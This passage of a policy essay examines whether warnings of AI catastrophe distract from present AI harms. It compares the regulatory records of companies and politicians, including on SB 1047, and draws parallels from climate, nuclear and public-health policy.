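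An unequal partnership can still be worth joining. Suppose an ethics group has a 10 per cent chance of getting a strong audit law by itself, and a 40 per cent chance of getting one half as strong with the help of safety groups. On average, the joint campaign achieves twice as much (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, against 0.1). The group should refuse only if the weaker law would block a better one later, or if it would lose supporters by appearing with people they distrust. Bender and Gebru could reasonably believe either, but this is a tactical judgement, and Narayanan and Deborah Raji made the opposite one when they contributed to the International AI Safety Report.

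### Charges about motive

Some safety writers suspect that the quarrel is more about status than attention. They point out that mostly the same people complain about incompetent police and corrupt police, so a headline about either helps them all. Geoffrey Hinton and Gebru, by contrast, are rivals. A government that acts on his warning seems to concede that he was right and she was wrong, and everything else he says gains authority at her expense. On this view, the critics call extinction warnings a distraction because they don't want the other group to rise. The critics make an equivalent charge when they say that people warn of extinction to gain money, influence or an excuse.

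We can't learn from either charge, or from the doubts about the signatories' sincerity, whether the warnings took effort away from present harms. Rivalry also isn't needed to explain Gebru's opposition. She thinks that the fear of extinction is baseless and that the people who spread it do harm, so she would have reason to oppose them even if she cared nothing about status.

However, the theory about status does include a causal claim. If officials who come to trust a safety researcher on extinction also start to trust his opinion that bias is a lesser problem, the warnings would reduce action on bias even if they took up none of the officials' time. Hinton's remark about Gebru's concerns could have this effect. Some safety writers therefore advise their colleagues never to ask for work on extinction *instead of* work on present harms.

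## Companies and accelerationists who say "focus on real harms"

DAIR aimed the distraction argument at AI companies in March 2023, and by June the head of one was making it himself. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a Canadian firm that sells language models to businesses, told the *Financial Times* that spending all our time debating extinction was "an absurd use of our time and the public's mind space" (Mollman, 2023). He thought a takeover by a superintelligence was exceptionally improbable. He said the real risks were bot farms that flood social media with accounts nobody can tell from people, and patients who trust a chatbot's medical advice.

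Deborah Raji said much the same that month, but she had no models to sell. One way to compare such speakers is to ask whether they backed a binding rule on the harms they named, meaning a law or regulation that somebody can enforce. Promises to cooperate and general support for sensible regulation don't count. Failing the test doesn't prove bad faith, since a person may honestly think that existing law is enough. But a speaker who calls for attention to a harm and then resists the rules that would reduce it does little to help its victims.

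### Cohere and Meta

Gomez saw "real room for regulation" in 2023, and his company, Cohere, later commented on Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which covered "high-impact" uses such as hiring, as well as general-purpose systems. Cohere's *Submission to the Committee for Study of AIDA* (2024) supported having a law and accepted duties for systems that pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, but most of its detailed requests would have narrowed the bill.

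One of them concerned the harm Gomez had put first. The bill would have required anyone who makes a general-purpose system available to do their best to let the public recognise its output as machine-made. Cohere wanted this duty to fall on deployers instead of developers. It argued that a deployer can remove a watermark without the developer knowing, and that only the deployer knows how customers will use the product. That is reasonable if the deployer is a hospital with a chatbot for patients, but in a bot farm the deployer is the person running the fake accounts, who will ignore the duty.

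Cohere also objected that the bill covered AI used in any part of hiring or employment, even if a human made the final decision. AI can contribute to harm even when humans make the final decision, as it did when police wrongly arrested Robert Williams after a false facial recognition match.

Gomez, Cohere's chief, had called extinction a distraction, but the company's other argument relied on laws written partly with catastrophe in mind. Cohere held up foreign rules as a better model because they were narrower, and praised Biden's executive order for concentrating on frontier models. It asked Parliament to limit one set of duties to general-purpose models in the EU's "systemic risk" category. The pending bill dealt largely with present harms, and Cohere cited the foreign laws because they would cover fewer of its products. The bill died in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended.

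On the morning the Bletchley summit opened, Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who was then Meta's president of global affairs, told the BBC that "proximate challenges" should not be "crowded out" by speculative and futuristic predictions (Forrest, 2023, *AI could be used to interfere with 2024 elections, Nick Clegg warns*). He compared the fears about AI with the moral panics over radio, the bicycle and video games. He also warned against premature regulation (Hogg, 2023, *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears to*).

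The immediate challenge Clegg had in mind was interference in the 2024 elections. He wanted industry and government to cooperate on it "right now". He thought it made more sense to regulate uses of AI than to micromanage the technology by law, but he did not propose a specific law in his remarks. Oliver Dowden, one of his successors as deputy prime minister, agreed that elections mattered and said the summit would discuss them. In February 2024, Meta joined other technology companies in a voluntary accord on election deepfakes.

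### LeCun and Ng

Yann LeCun, Clegg's colleague at Meta, ridiculed the fear of superintelligence more often than he called it a distraction. In 2023 he compared rules against superhuman AI to regulating transatlantic jet flights in 1925. He wanted governments to regulate applications of AI and leave research and development alone. This would allow strict rules on hiring software, but he seldom campaigned for any.

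Andrew Ng, who accused large companies of spreading fear to hold back open-source models, backed enforceable rules against specific present harms, though these rules would not have cost his start-ups much. In his newsletter in August 2024 he praised the Federal Trade Commission's ban on fake product reviews and the Senate's passage of the DEFIANCE Act, which would let people sue over fake sexual images of themselves. He liked both measures because they targeted harmful uses rather than general-purpose technology.

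### Andreessen rejects both sets of worries

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested heavily in AI, is probably the best-known accelerationist. Accelerationists think companies should develop AI as fast as possible and oppose most rules that would slow them. In an essay the firm published in June 2023, Andreessen made two versions of the distraction argument. He wrote that a moral panic inflates what may be a legitimate concern until it becomes "harder to confront actually serious concerns", and that the world would be safer if the effort to ban AI went into using it for defence against criminals and hostile states.

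Andreessen explains the panic about AI by comparing it to Prohibition. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers wanted the ban so they could sell illegal alcohol at a high price. In AI, he argues, sincere believers in catastrophe give cover to companies that want regulation to protect them from competitors. He thinks the same thing happened after the 2008 financial crisis, when Congress set out to break the power of the big banks and they ended up bigger. Amba Kak also distrusts companies that ask for regulation, so she and Andreessen might nearly agree up to this point.

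Andreessen lists the "AI ethicist" alongside the "AI safety expert" among the people he says are paid to be doomers. He considers five supposed risks and rejects four: that AI will kill us, ruin society with hate speech and misinformation, take our jobs, or cause crippling inequality. He describes the worry about bias as a pretext for censorship. He accepts only the fifth risk, that AI will help bad people do bad things, but says "We don't even need new laws" to deal with it. Every proposed bad use he knows of is already illegal, he says, and if someone finds one that isn't, "we ban that use."

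One such use already existed. In June 2023 no federal law made it a crime to publish a fake sexual image of an adult, and Congress did not pass one until the Take It Down Act of 2025. By his own rule, Andreessen should have wanted a ban. His essay also offers no remedy for Williams or for the Black patients whose needs the health-care program underestimated, because those harms came from institutions using ordinary software, and nobody intended to do wrong.

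Four months later he published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which lists as enemies the ideas he considers bad. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) reprints the list, which includes "existential risk", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "social responsibility". According to 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*, he argued that slowing AI causes deaths that AI would have prevented. The piece links him to effective accelerationism, an online movement that wants technology to advance with as few limits as possible.

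### The campaign against SB 1047

The argument influenced legislation most in California. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to reduce catastrophic risk. The Hill reported that it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general and be able to turn off any model they controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The harms the bill covered were disasters, such as a weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack that does $500 million of damage.

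*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum" of effective regulation, because companies would not need a licence or other permission to train a model. The bill therefore required less than Altman had proposed to the Senate the year before. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that OpenAI opposed it anyway, along with Google and Meta, while Anthropic and Musk cautiously supported it. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women, whose members had reason to fear deepfakes, also asked for the bill to become law.

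The companies mostly said that the bill would damage innovation. In a letter of 2 August, a16z (2024) told Wiener that it would discourage investment and weaken America's lead. The complaint that the bill ignored real harms came mainly from Representative Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the House science committee. In a letter of 7 August, on the website of the committee's Democrats, she wrote that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental damage and job losses. She also thought it premature, because there were no standard tests yet that a developer could use to confirm that a model would not cause a disaster.

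Two days later CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, used her letter to support its own opposition to the bill. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had just founded an AI start-up with money from a16z, wrote that month that the bill did nothing about bias and deepfakes. But she mainly argued that it would hurt small developers already "at a disadvantage to today's tech giants" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Lofgren and other members of Congress from California then asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill. GovTech's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill* reports that they too criticised its focus on the most extreme risks.

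Their objection is weaker than the distraction argument. Lofgren showed that SB 1047 left out discrimination, but did not show that the bill took anything away from people who suffer it. California's legislators were also passing many bills on present harms at the time.

Wiener had already dropped several provisions, including a new state agency and a criminal penalty for false statements. The European Audiovisual Observatory gives the final votes as 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate.

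### The veto and the bills Newsom signed

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. The California Governor's Office's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) gives two main reasons. The first is that the law would create a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as large ones. The second is that it would impose strict standards on even a large model's "most basic functions", regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

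Newsom was right that a threshold based on training costs misses dangerous small models, such as the medicine-designing system that proposed chemical weapons. But that gap is a reason to add such models to the law or pass a second law about uses, and neither required a veto. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, a commentary from the safety side, TheZvi did not believe that the governor really thought the bill was too narrow, and attributed the veto to lobbying and political calculation. Senator Scott Wiener's office said the veto left the companies with "no binding restrictions" from American policymakers.

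Newsom did sign binding laws on present harms that month. One made it a crime to spread fake sexual images of real people, and another extended the law on child sexual abuse material to images made with AI. Others required large platforms to deal with election deepfakes, gave performers more control over digital copies of themselves, and barred health insurers from letting software alone decide that a treatment was unnecessary. A federal judge struck down two of the election laws in 2025.

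AB 2930, the bill closest to his own objection, would have made companies assess whether software that makes important decisions about people discriminates against them. Business groups fought it, amendments narrowed it to employment, and it died on 31 August without a final vote, three days after the Assembly passed SB 1047. Lobbying is a simpler explanation for its failure than the idea that the fight over catastrophe had used up legislators' energy, since companies had also fought an earlier version in 2023, before SB 1047 existed.

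In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. Two weeks later he vetoed SB 7, which would have stopped employers from relying on software alone to discipline or dismiss workers. The chamber of commerce, which had cited Lofgren's concern about present harms, opposed SB 7. Workers already had some protection, because California's civil rights regulators had applied the law against discrimination to hiring software. Still, a year after rejecting SB 1047 because it ignored whether AI was used in critical decisions, Newsom had approved a law on catastrophe but no new statute on dismissal by algorithm.

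### Overriding the states

Lofgren welcomed the veto and wanted Washington to handle the matter (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI*, 2024). After Trump returned to office, Washington mostly tried to stop the states from acting.

J. D. Vance said in Paris in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. He said that when a large incumbent asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. Kak or Gary Marcus could have said that, but Vance did not ask for stronger rules on present harms. He complained about European privacy and online content laws, and said that protecting a child from a predator was very different from keeping adults away from opinions that a government calls misinformation.

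In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep the ban. The ban would have affected rules about both catastrophe and discrimination, and Congress offered nothing to replace either. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

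Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order that had little to do with fear of extinction. He told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. His main example of a bad law was Colorado's act against algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force AI models to give false answers. The order also called for a national law that would override state AI laws except their protections for children.

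### Did they back a rule?

The table applies the test to each speaker.

| Speaker | Harm named | What they did about binding rules | Backed one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gomez, Cohere | Bot farms, chatbots' medical advice | Cohere supported a Canadian law in principle, but wanted to take the duty to identify AI output off developers | In part |
| Clegg, Meta | Election interference | Preferred rules on uses to rules on technology; Meta signed a voluntary accord | No particular rule |
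| LeCun, Meta | Harmful applications in general | Favoured regulating applications and not research | In principle |
| Ng | Fake reviews, fake sexual images | Praised the federal ban on the first and the Senate's bill on the second | Yes |
| Andreessen, a16z | Crimes committed with AI | Saw no need for new laws; would ban any newly found bad use | No |
| Lofgren | Misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes, environment, jobs | Had co-written a privacy bill that lets people ask for human review of automated decisions | Yes, on some |
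| CalChamber | Lofgren's list | Opposed SB 7, on automated dismissal | No |
| Newsom | High-risk uses, critical decisions, sensitive data | Signed laws on deepfakes and health insurance; vetoed SB 7 | In part |
| Trump's White House | Fake sexual images, harm to children | Signed the Take It Down Act; attacked Colorado's law on discrimination | In part |

The two politicians from California did better than most of the companies. Rules against sexual deepfakes attracted far more support than rules against biased decisions. Almost no business loses money when a state bans sexual deepfakes, whereas a rule on hiring software affects every large employer and every firm that sells the software. It therefore helps to ask which harms a company means when it says "real harms".

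None of this makes the distraction argument false. Clegg could have been right that futuristic predictions were crowding out attention to election interference, whatever Meta stood to gain. But the record does weaken the claim that AI companies profit chiefly from fear of catastrophe. A venture capital firm with a large stake in AI probably wouldn't have called that fear a cult if frightening the public were the surest way to attract investors and escape regulation.

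A better account is that companies argue against whichever rule is most immediate. When California was considering a bill on catastrophic risks, businesses there found a congresswoman's concern about discrimination useful in opposing it. When Canada was considering a bill on high-impact uses, Cohere pointed to countries that concentrated on frontier models. On this account, the critics were right that talk of the distant future can deflect rules about present harms, but they missed that the reverse is equally possible. The evidence here is only one Canadian brief and one Californian campaign, but each company's submissions on both kinds of bill are mostly public, so somebody could check.

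### How the critics regard these allies

The critics who first made this argument have not welcomed the company heads who repeat it. On the technology site Disconnect, a rebuttal of Andreessen's essay introduced him as a man whose firm had been one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency and now needed a new story. It pointed out that he dismissed warnings about social problems along with warnings about extinction. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna think accelerationists who mock the doomsayers are promoting a product that doesn't exist, just as the doomsayers are.

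They also differ about what should be discussed instead of extinction. The Senate's second forum, in October 2023, brought Andreessen, Gomez and Max Tegmark together with civil rights advocates. Beforehand, Gomez complained to Axios that risks out of science fiction "take attention away from real tangible risks". Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Axios that she wanted to attack what she called a false choice between dealing with AI's risks and innovation.

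Suresh Venkatasubramanian told VentureBeat afterwards that existential risk had come up but had not dominated. The conversation turned instead to innovation, the forum's stated subject. He still thought the guests had spent too little time on specific regulatory frameworks, and he was unhappy that the series had no forum on civil rights, though the fourth forum, eight days later, partly filled that gap.

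The clearest break came over the ban on state AI laws, which the companies were asking Congress to pass. The week the House passed it, Amba Kak told a House subcommittee that she opposed it because state laws were Americans' main protection against the harms she had wanted people to focus on.

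## The same dispute in climate, nuclear and security policy

People accused one another of distraction over hurricanes, hydrogen bombs and smallpox long before the pause letter. Governments have since had time to change laws and budgets in those cases, so we can better judge whether the accusations were right. None of the cases matches AI exactly. Climate scientists, for example, can measure the warming they warn about.

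### Sea walls and emissions

Governments can respond to climate change by cutting emissions, which experts call mitigation, or by preparing for floods, heat and drought, which they call adaptation. Cuts affect temperatures only decades later, while a sea wall works as soon as it is finished. In the 1990s many campaigners thought that talk of adaptation would weaken support for cutting emissions, because people who felt protected would stop caring. Al Gore, soon to be the American vice-president, called adaptation a "kind of laziness" in 1992. His argument was the reverse of the one about AI, because he thought work on nearer harms would distract from a larger, later danger.

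In the *Nature* paper *Climate change 2007*, Pielke, Prins and two other policy scholars (2007) argued that a "political obsession" with emissions drew attention away from what was flooding people. In the Philippines, officials had begun to worry about the sea rising by 1 to 3 millimetres a year, while groundwater pumping was lowering the land by several centimetres a year, and in places by more than ten. If the land sinks by 50 millimetres and the sea rises by 3, halting the sea's rise removes about 6 per cent of the problem. They also cited an estimate that the number of people at risk of malaria would double by 2080 without any climate change, and that climate change would add at most 7 per cent to the risk.

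They blamed limited political attention and the UN climate treaty's definition of adaptation, which covered only responses to man-made warming. A poor coastal town could ask for help with the extra flooding that warming caused, but not with the flooding it already had. The critics of AI warnings fear that legislators will use a similarly narrow definition when they write rules for frontier models.

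A writer at Grist, an environmental news site, called Pielke a "delayer" because he would not name his target concentration of carbon dioxide. Gore, however, changed his mind about adaptation. "I used to think adaptation subtracted from our efforts on prevention," he told *The Economist*. Pielke welcomed the remark in *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation* (2008).

Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015), in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, ran two experiments to test Gore's old fear that talk of adaptation reduces support for cutting emissions. They found no sign of this in either one. In the first, people read a news article about an irrigation technology that was said to improve efficiency, cut emissions or protect farms from drought, depending on the version. Political moderates who read the drought version gave climate change a higher priority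 than other moderates did, and were more supportive of a subsidy for the technology. The second experiment did not replicate this result.

Those participants could support everything at once, as Hoes and Gilardi's could when they rated the dangers of AI. In *Balancing Climate Change Mitigation and National Adaptation*, Heckenhahn, Feldhaus and Löschel (2024) instead had 2,182 Germans each divide €10 between projects that cut emissions and projects that help Germany adapt. They told participants that only a tenth of the decisions would be paid out. Some participants first read that extreme weather would increase either slightly or drastically in Germany this decade, while others read the same about the whole world by 2100.

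| What participants read | To cutting emissions | To adaptation in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Slight increase in Germany this decade | €5.77 | €4.23 |
| Drastic increase in Germany this decade | €5.33 | €4.67 |
| Slight increase worldwide by 2100 | €5.51 | €4.49 |
| Drastic increase worldwide by 2100 | €5.87 | €4.13 |
| Nothing about extreme weather | €5.30 | €4.70 |

People who read alarming news about the distant future gave about 36 cents less of every €10 to protection at home than people who read mild news about the same future. The researchers assigned the news at random, and the result matches what critics say warnings of extinction do to present harms. The effect is small, however, and news about the near danger shifted a similar sum toward protection at home. The comparison also matters, because people who read about drastic changes in Germany gave almost exactly what people who read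 nothing gave, though only 188 people read nothing. Because nobody could give more than €10, the experiment can't show whether either kind of news would have made people more generous overall.

### The finite pool of worry

Richards and his co-authors borrowed the phrase "finite pool of worry" for their article on AI. The psychologist Elke Weber developed the hypothesis behind the phrase in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. She proposed that people have a limited capacity for worry, so when they worry more about one threat they worry less about others. Concern about climate change fell after the recession of 2008, which seemed to confirm the hypothesis.

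Covid-19 was a much harder test, since few new worries have ever arrived so fast. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They used four measures of how serious people thought climate change was. Three did not change significantly, and the fourth fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. During lockdown, 55 per cent called climate change the bigger threat to the future of the world and 33 per cent chose Covid. The two were level as threats to the United Kingdom.

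In about 124 million British tweets, the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 per cent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 per cent in its first months. If people tweeted more while they were stuck at home, the number of these tweets fell less sharply than the share.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same split in cities in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to Covid rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about it did not. People who worried more about Covid were also more likely to support climate policies. Weber, who proposed the hypothesis, was one of the researchers whose findings weakened it. They suggest that attention, rather than worry, may be finite.

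If AI is similar, surveys of worry like Hoes and Gilardi's are the wrong way to measure diversion. But Covid took attention from climate change with daily death counts and closed schools, whereas the extinction statement was a single sentence and few people searched for its subject.

### Gates's memo and the aid budget

Bill Gates, who signed the extinction statement in 2023, made the distraction argument about climate change two years later. In *Three tough truths about climate* (Gates, 2025), a memo addressed to the UN climate summit in Brazil, he wrote that a "doomsday outlook" led campaigners to concentrate on near-term emissions goals and diverted resources from better ways to improve lives. He added that aid for the poorest countries was never more than 1 per cent of rich countries' budgets and is now shrinking, and that Gavi, which buys vaccines for those countries' children, will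 have 25 per cent less money over the next five years than over the last five. He told reporters that he would accept another 0.1 degrees of warming to get rid of malaria.

Many climate scientists and economists objected. Jeffrey Sachs of Columbia University saw "no reason to pit poverty reduction versus climate transformation" (Castanet's *Bill Gates calls for climate fight to shift focus from curbing emissions*), and Chris Field of Stanford wanted investment for both the short and the long term. David Ho, a marine scientist at the University of Hawaiʻi, said that the things Gates cares about "are affected by climate" (Climate-Colored Goggles' *Enough climate hushing, more listening to scientists*). Wagner (2025), in *How to Measure Climate Progress*, called the doomsday view a strawman. He granted that philanthropists have limited money but pointed out that most clean energy funding isn't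 charity. Investors build solar farms for profit and would not otherwise spend that money on vaccines.

Gates is right about the aid budget, where his argument is strongest. Rich countries promised in 2009 to give poor ones "new and additional" money for climate projects. *Seeing Double*, by the aid charity CARE, estimates that they took 93 per cent of what they reported between 2011 and 2020 from development aid. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, estimates 52 per cent. John Nordbo, a climate adviser at CARE Denmark, explains that the estimates differ because they use different baselines. CARE counts money as new only if it comes on top of the old promise to spend 0.7 per cent of national income on aid, while the Center counts anything above what countries spent in 2009.

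Neither baseline shows how much aid countries would have given without climate change. Suppose a country gave $10 billion in aid in 2009 and $11 billion in 2019, including $3 billion for climate projects. Measured against 2009, $1 billion of the climate money is new and the other $2 billion came out of other aid, such as health and schools. Measured against the 0.7 per cent promise, which would cost this country $14 billion, none of it is new. But if the country would otherwise have cut its aid to $8 billion, all $3 billion is new. Most rich countries have never kept the 0.7 per cent promise, so it is a poor guess at what they would have given. Still, the same ministries paid for climate projects and other aid out of budgets that grew slowly, so it would be surprising if the climate projects had taken no money from the rest.

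Gavi's shortfall has a different cause. Governments cut aid in 2025 while they and their businesses were retreating from climate goals. If fear of climate doom had been diverting money from vaccines, that retreat should have freed some up. Wagner adds that Gates has reduced his climate giving to offset some of President Trump's aid cuts, so he is moving money from a later harm to a present one. Trump announced that Gates's memo had won him "the War on the Climate Change Hoax" (Climate-Colored Goggles' *Climate scientists explain what Bill Gates got wrong*), although Gates had written that climate change needs to be solved.

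### Dirty air and a warming planet

The dispute over air pollution and climate change is the closest match to the one about AI, because the present harm and the future one come from the same chimneys. Polluted air contributes to about a tenth of all deaths worldwide. In a 2023 podcast interview, Rob Wiblin asked why campaigners had concentrated on carbon dioxide, when support for cutting it is hard to win because the benefits are spread across the whole world, and people who clean up their own air benefit at once. Santosh Harish, who made grants on air quality for Open Philanthropy, didn't think climate change had been a distraction. He said rich countries took up climate change after they had controlled air pollution, and poor countries never forgot about dirty air.

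The figures fit his account but don't prove it. Over the last decade, exposure to outdoor air pollution fell in richer countries and stayed very high in poorer ones. But richer countries might have cleaned their air even faster if nobody had raised global warming.

Two harms with the same source don't always have the same remedy either. Wagner cites an estimate that each ton of carbon dioxide emitted today will kill about 0.0002 people. Suppose a coal plant emits 4 million tons a year and its smoke kills 100 people a year nearby. By that estimate, one year of its carbon dioxide will eventually kill about 800 people, most of them far away. Filters on the chimney might prevent 90 of the local deaths but none of the 800. Closing the plant would prevent all 900. Clean-air and climate campaigners can both ask for closure, but they want different things if the government can only afford filters.

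Sometimes a remedy for one harm makes another worse. In 2001 Britain began taxing new cars according to their carbon dioxide emissions. Diesel engines emit less carbon dioxide per mile than petrol engines, and partly because of the tax, diesel's share of new cars rose from about one in seven to about half in ten years. But diesels emit more nitrogen oxides and soot, which people breathe in the street. Removing the sulphur from coal smoke, in turn, makes the air cleaner but lets the planet warm slightly faster, because the sulphur reflects sunlight.

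Ministers neglected dirty air here because they judged cars by the wrong measure, not because climate change had used up their attention. Critics of AI warnings rarely describe this kind of damage, though Narayanan and Kapoor come close when they object to keeping powerful models in very few hands. A rule that lowered the risk of AI catastrophe but concentrated AI in two or three companies would be the equivalent of the diesel tax.

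### Fallout and the bomb

Success in reducing fallout, the radioactive dust that nuclear explosions scatter, may have reduced concern about nuclear war. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. Its fallout made all 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat ill, and one of them died that September. From 1958 scientists and volunteers in St Louis collected children's baby teeth and found rising amounts of strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body treats like calcium. Contaminated milk concerned even parents who had no opinion about nuclear strategy.

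The treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space, but did not limit the weapons themselves. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators that the chiefs worried most that euphoria would lead the West to lower its guard against the Soviet Union. To win the chiefs' support, President Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground tests, and the United States eventually carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

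The historian Paul Boyer described the result in his 1984 article "From Activism to Apathy". He reported that 64 per cent of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16 per cent did in 1964. The American stockpile kept growing until it passed 31,000 warheads in 1967, and the Soviet one grew roughly tenfold between 1963 and the mid-1980s. The euphoria Taylor feared did arrive, but it seems to have weakened the campaign for disarmament far more than the armed forces.

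Boyer attributed only part of this to the treaty. The Vietnam War absorbed the energies of many campaigners, and experts had made deterrence sound reassuring and too complicated for laymen. The Cuban missile crisis had also ended peacefully ten months before the treaty, which would have calmed people anyway. The loss was temporary. In June 1982, perhaps a million people gathered in New York to protest against nuclear weapons, even though there was no fallout to prompt them.

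Even so, this case should trouble safety campaigners who plan to win regulation by talking about jobs and children, as Trippenbach and colleagues advise. The campaigners of the 1950s had a vivid present harm that pointed to a larger danger. They won a law against the present harm, and much of the public then disengaged.

### Smallpox shots and tuberculosis clinics

The clearest complaint that preparing for a catastrophe took effort away from everyday harms comes from American public health. In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people. Congress raised its grants to state and local health departments for bioterrorism from well under $100 million a year to roughly $1 billion. In December 2002, with a war against Iraq approaching, President Bush announced a campaign to vaccinate about half a million health workers against smallpox, which no one had caught since 1978.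 Millions of police officers, firefighters and others were to follow.

Nobody found any smallpox in Iraq, and fewer than 40,000 civilians had taken the vaccine by the end of 2003. Some of them developed heart inflammation, and three people died of heart attacks in the weeks after vaccination, though doctors could not establish that the vaccine was the cause.

In "The Pitfalls of Bioterrorism Preparedness", published in the *American Journal of Public Health* in 2004, Hillel Cohen, Robert Gould and Victor Sidel argued that preparedness programmes had wasted public health resources with no evidence of benefit. They were not neutral, since Sidel had helped found Physicians for Social Responsibility, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, and all three blamed American military laboratories for the anthrax. But their complaint about diversion doesn't depend on their politics, because the people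 who were to plan the vaccinations, screen the volunteers and give the injections were largely the nurses and epidemiologists who already traced tuberculosis and immunised children.

More money does not solve that problem quickly. If a county with ten public health nurses assigns three of them to smallpox for four months, it loses a year of one nurse's ordinary work, and even a large federal grant can't replace that work in time because training a nurse takes longer than four months. Many states were also cutting their own health budgets as tax revenue fell after the 2001 recession, so a health department could close a clinic in the same year it received the largest federal grant in its history.

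Supporters of the spending replied that new laboratories and disease detectives would also be useful in ordinary outbreaks, and some were, for instance in the 2009 influenza pandemic. This argument is much stronger for the laboratories than for the smallpox vaccination campaign, which produced little beyond a group of vaccinated nurses.

### Terrorism and the storm

Hurricane Katrina flooded much of New Orleans in August 2005 and killed more than a thousand people. Pielke and colleagues complained that the debate afterwards focused on whether global warming had caused the storm, although scientists had known for decades that such a disaster was coming. Emergency managers blamed the war on terrorism for drawing the country's attention away from such disasters.

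They had some reason to. In 2003 Congress had moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which responds to floods and storms, into the new Department of Homeland Security, whose main purpose was to prevent terrorist attacks. FEMA lost control of the grants that help local services prepare. In July 2005, a few weeks before the storm, Congress's auditors reported that almost three-quarters of the money the department gave to police, firefighters and other first responders that year came from programmes explicitly focused on terrorism. FEMA had rehearsed its response to a hurricane in New Orleans in July 2004, in an exercise that predicted about 60,000 deaths, but officials then put off some of the follow-up work because they lacked about $15,000 for travel.

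The auditors also found that 30 of the 36 skills first responders needed would be useful in both terrorist attacks and natural disasters. Some of the neglect of natural disasters began before the September 11 attacks. In February 2001, seven months earlier, the Bush administration proposed abolishing Project Impact, a $25 million programme that helped towns protect themselves against disasters.

Walter Maestri, who ran emergency management in a parish next to New Orleans, said in 2004 that the money for the levees seemed to have gone to homeland security and the war in Iraq. Engineers later found that several of the floodwalls gave way because of faulty design, before the water reached the height they were meant to withstand. More money might have paid for better inspections, but finishing the planned work would not have saved those walls. The diversion was real and probably made the rescue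 slower and more chaotic, but it didn't cause the flood.

### When effort moved, and whether AI met the conditions

Effort shifted most clearly from one problem to the other where a single organisation funded both from a budget that barely grew, where the same people had to work on both, or where leaders told an existing agency to prioritise one.

| Case | Budget nearly fixed? | Same staff? | Order to change priorities? | What happened |
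|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate projects and other aid | Yes | Partly | Yes, the promise of 2009 | Other aid probably lost money; the amount depends on the baseline |
| Smallpox and routine public health | No, it grew sharply | Yes | Yes | Local departments lost staff time |
| Terrorism and natural disasters | Largely, for FEMA | Yes | Yes, the move of 2003 | Planning suffered; faulty design broke the floodwalls |
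| Covid and climate change | Not for worry | Does not apply | No | Attention fell, worry did not |
| Fallout and nuclear war | No | No | No | Concern about war faded after the treaty |

Shared staff seem to matter more than a fixed budget, since health departments lost nurses' time even in years when their federal grants multiplied. Public concern about nuclear testing fell although none of the three conditions held, because people had won the test ban.

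The budget condition was mostly not met for AI in 2023, when press coverage and public money were both growing and the two camps had separate funders. AI policy had no equivalent of the aid budget, where a ministry could add a climate project only by giving up something else or asking for more money.

Governments also did not generally order the bodies that police present harms to change course. On 25 April 2023, between the pause letter and the extinction statement, four American agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, jointly promised to enforce existing law against discrimination by automated systems. The agencies had their own lawyers and kept their own priorities. The British institute that dropped bias from its work in 2025 does fit the smallpox pattern, because a minister instructed a single organisation with a single staff,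 but that was more than a year later.

Present harms and catastrophic risks were most likely to compete for staff, because the few officials who understood machine learning often had to deal with both, as the negotiators of the EU's AI Act did. In the United States, this most likely happened at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary technical standards and had published a long report on bias in AI in 2022. Biden's order gave the institute 270 days to produce guidance that included tests for dangerous models, and Congress later set aside at most $10 million for its new work on AI safety.

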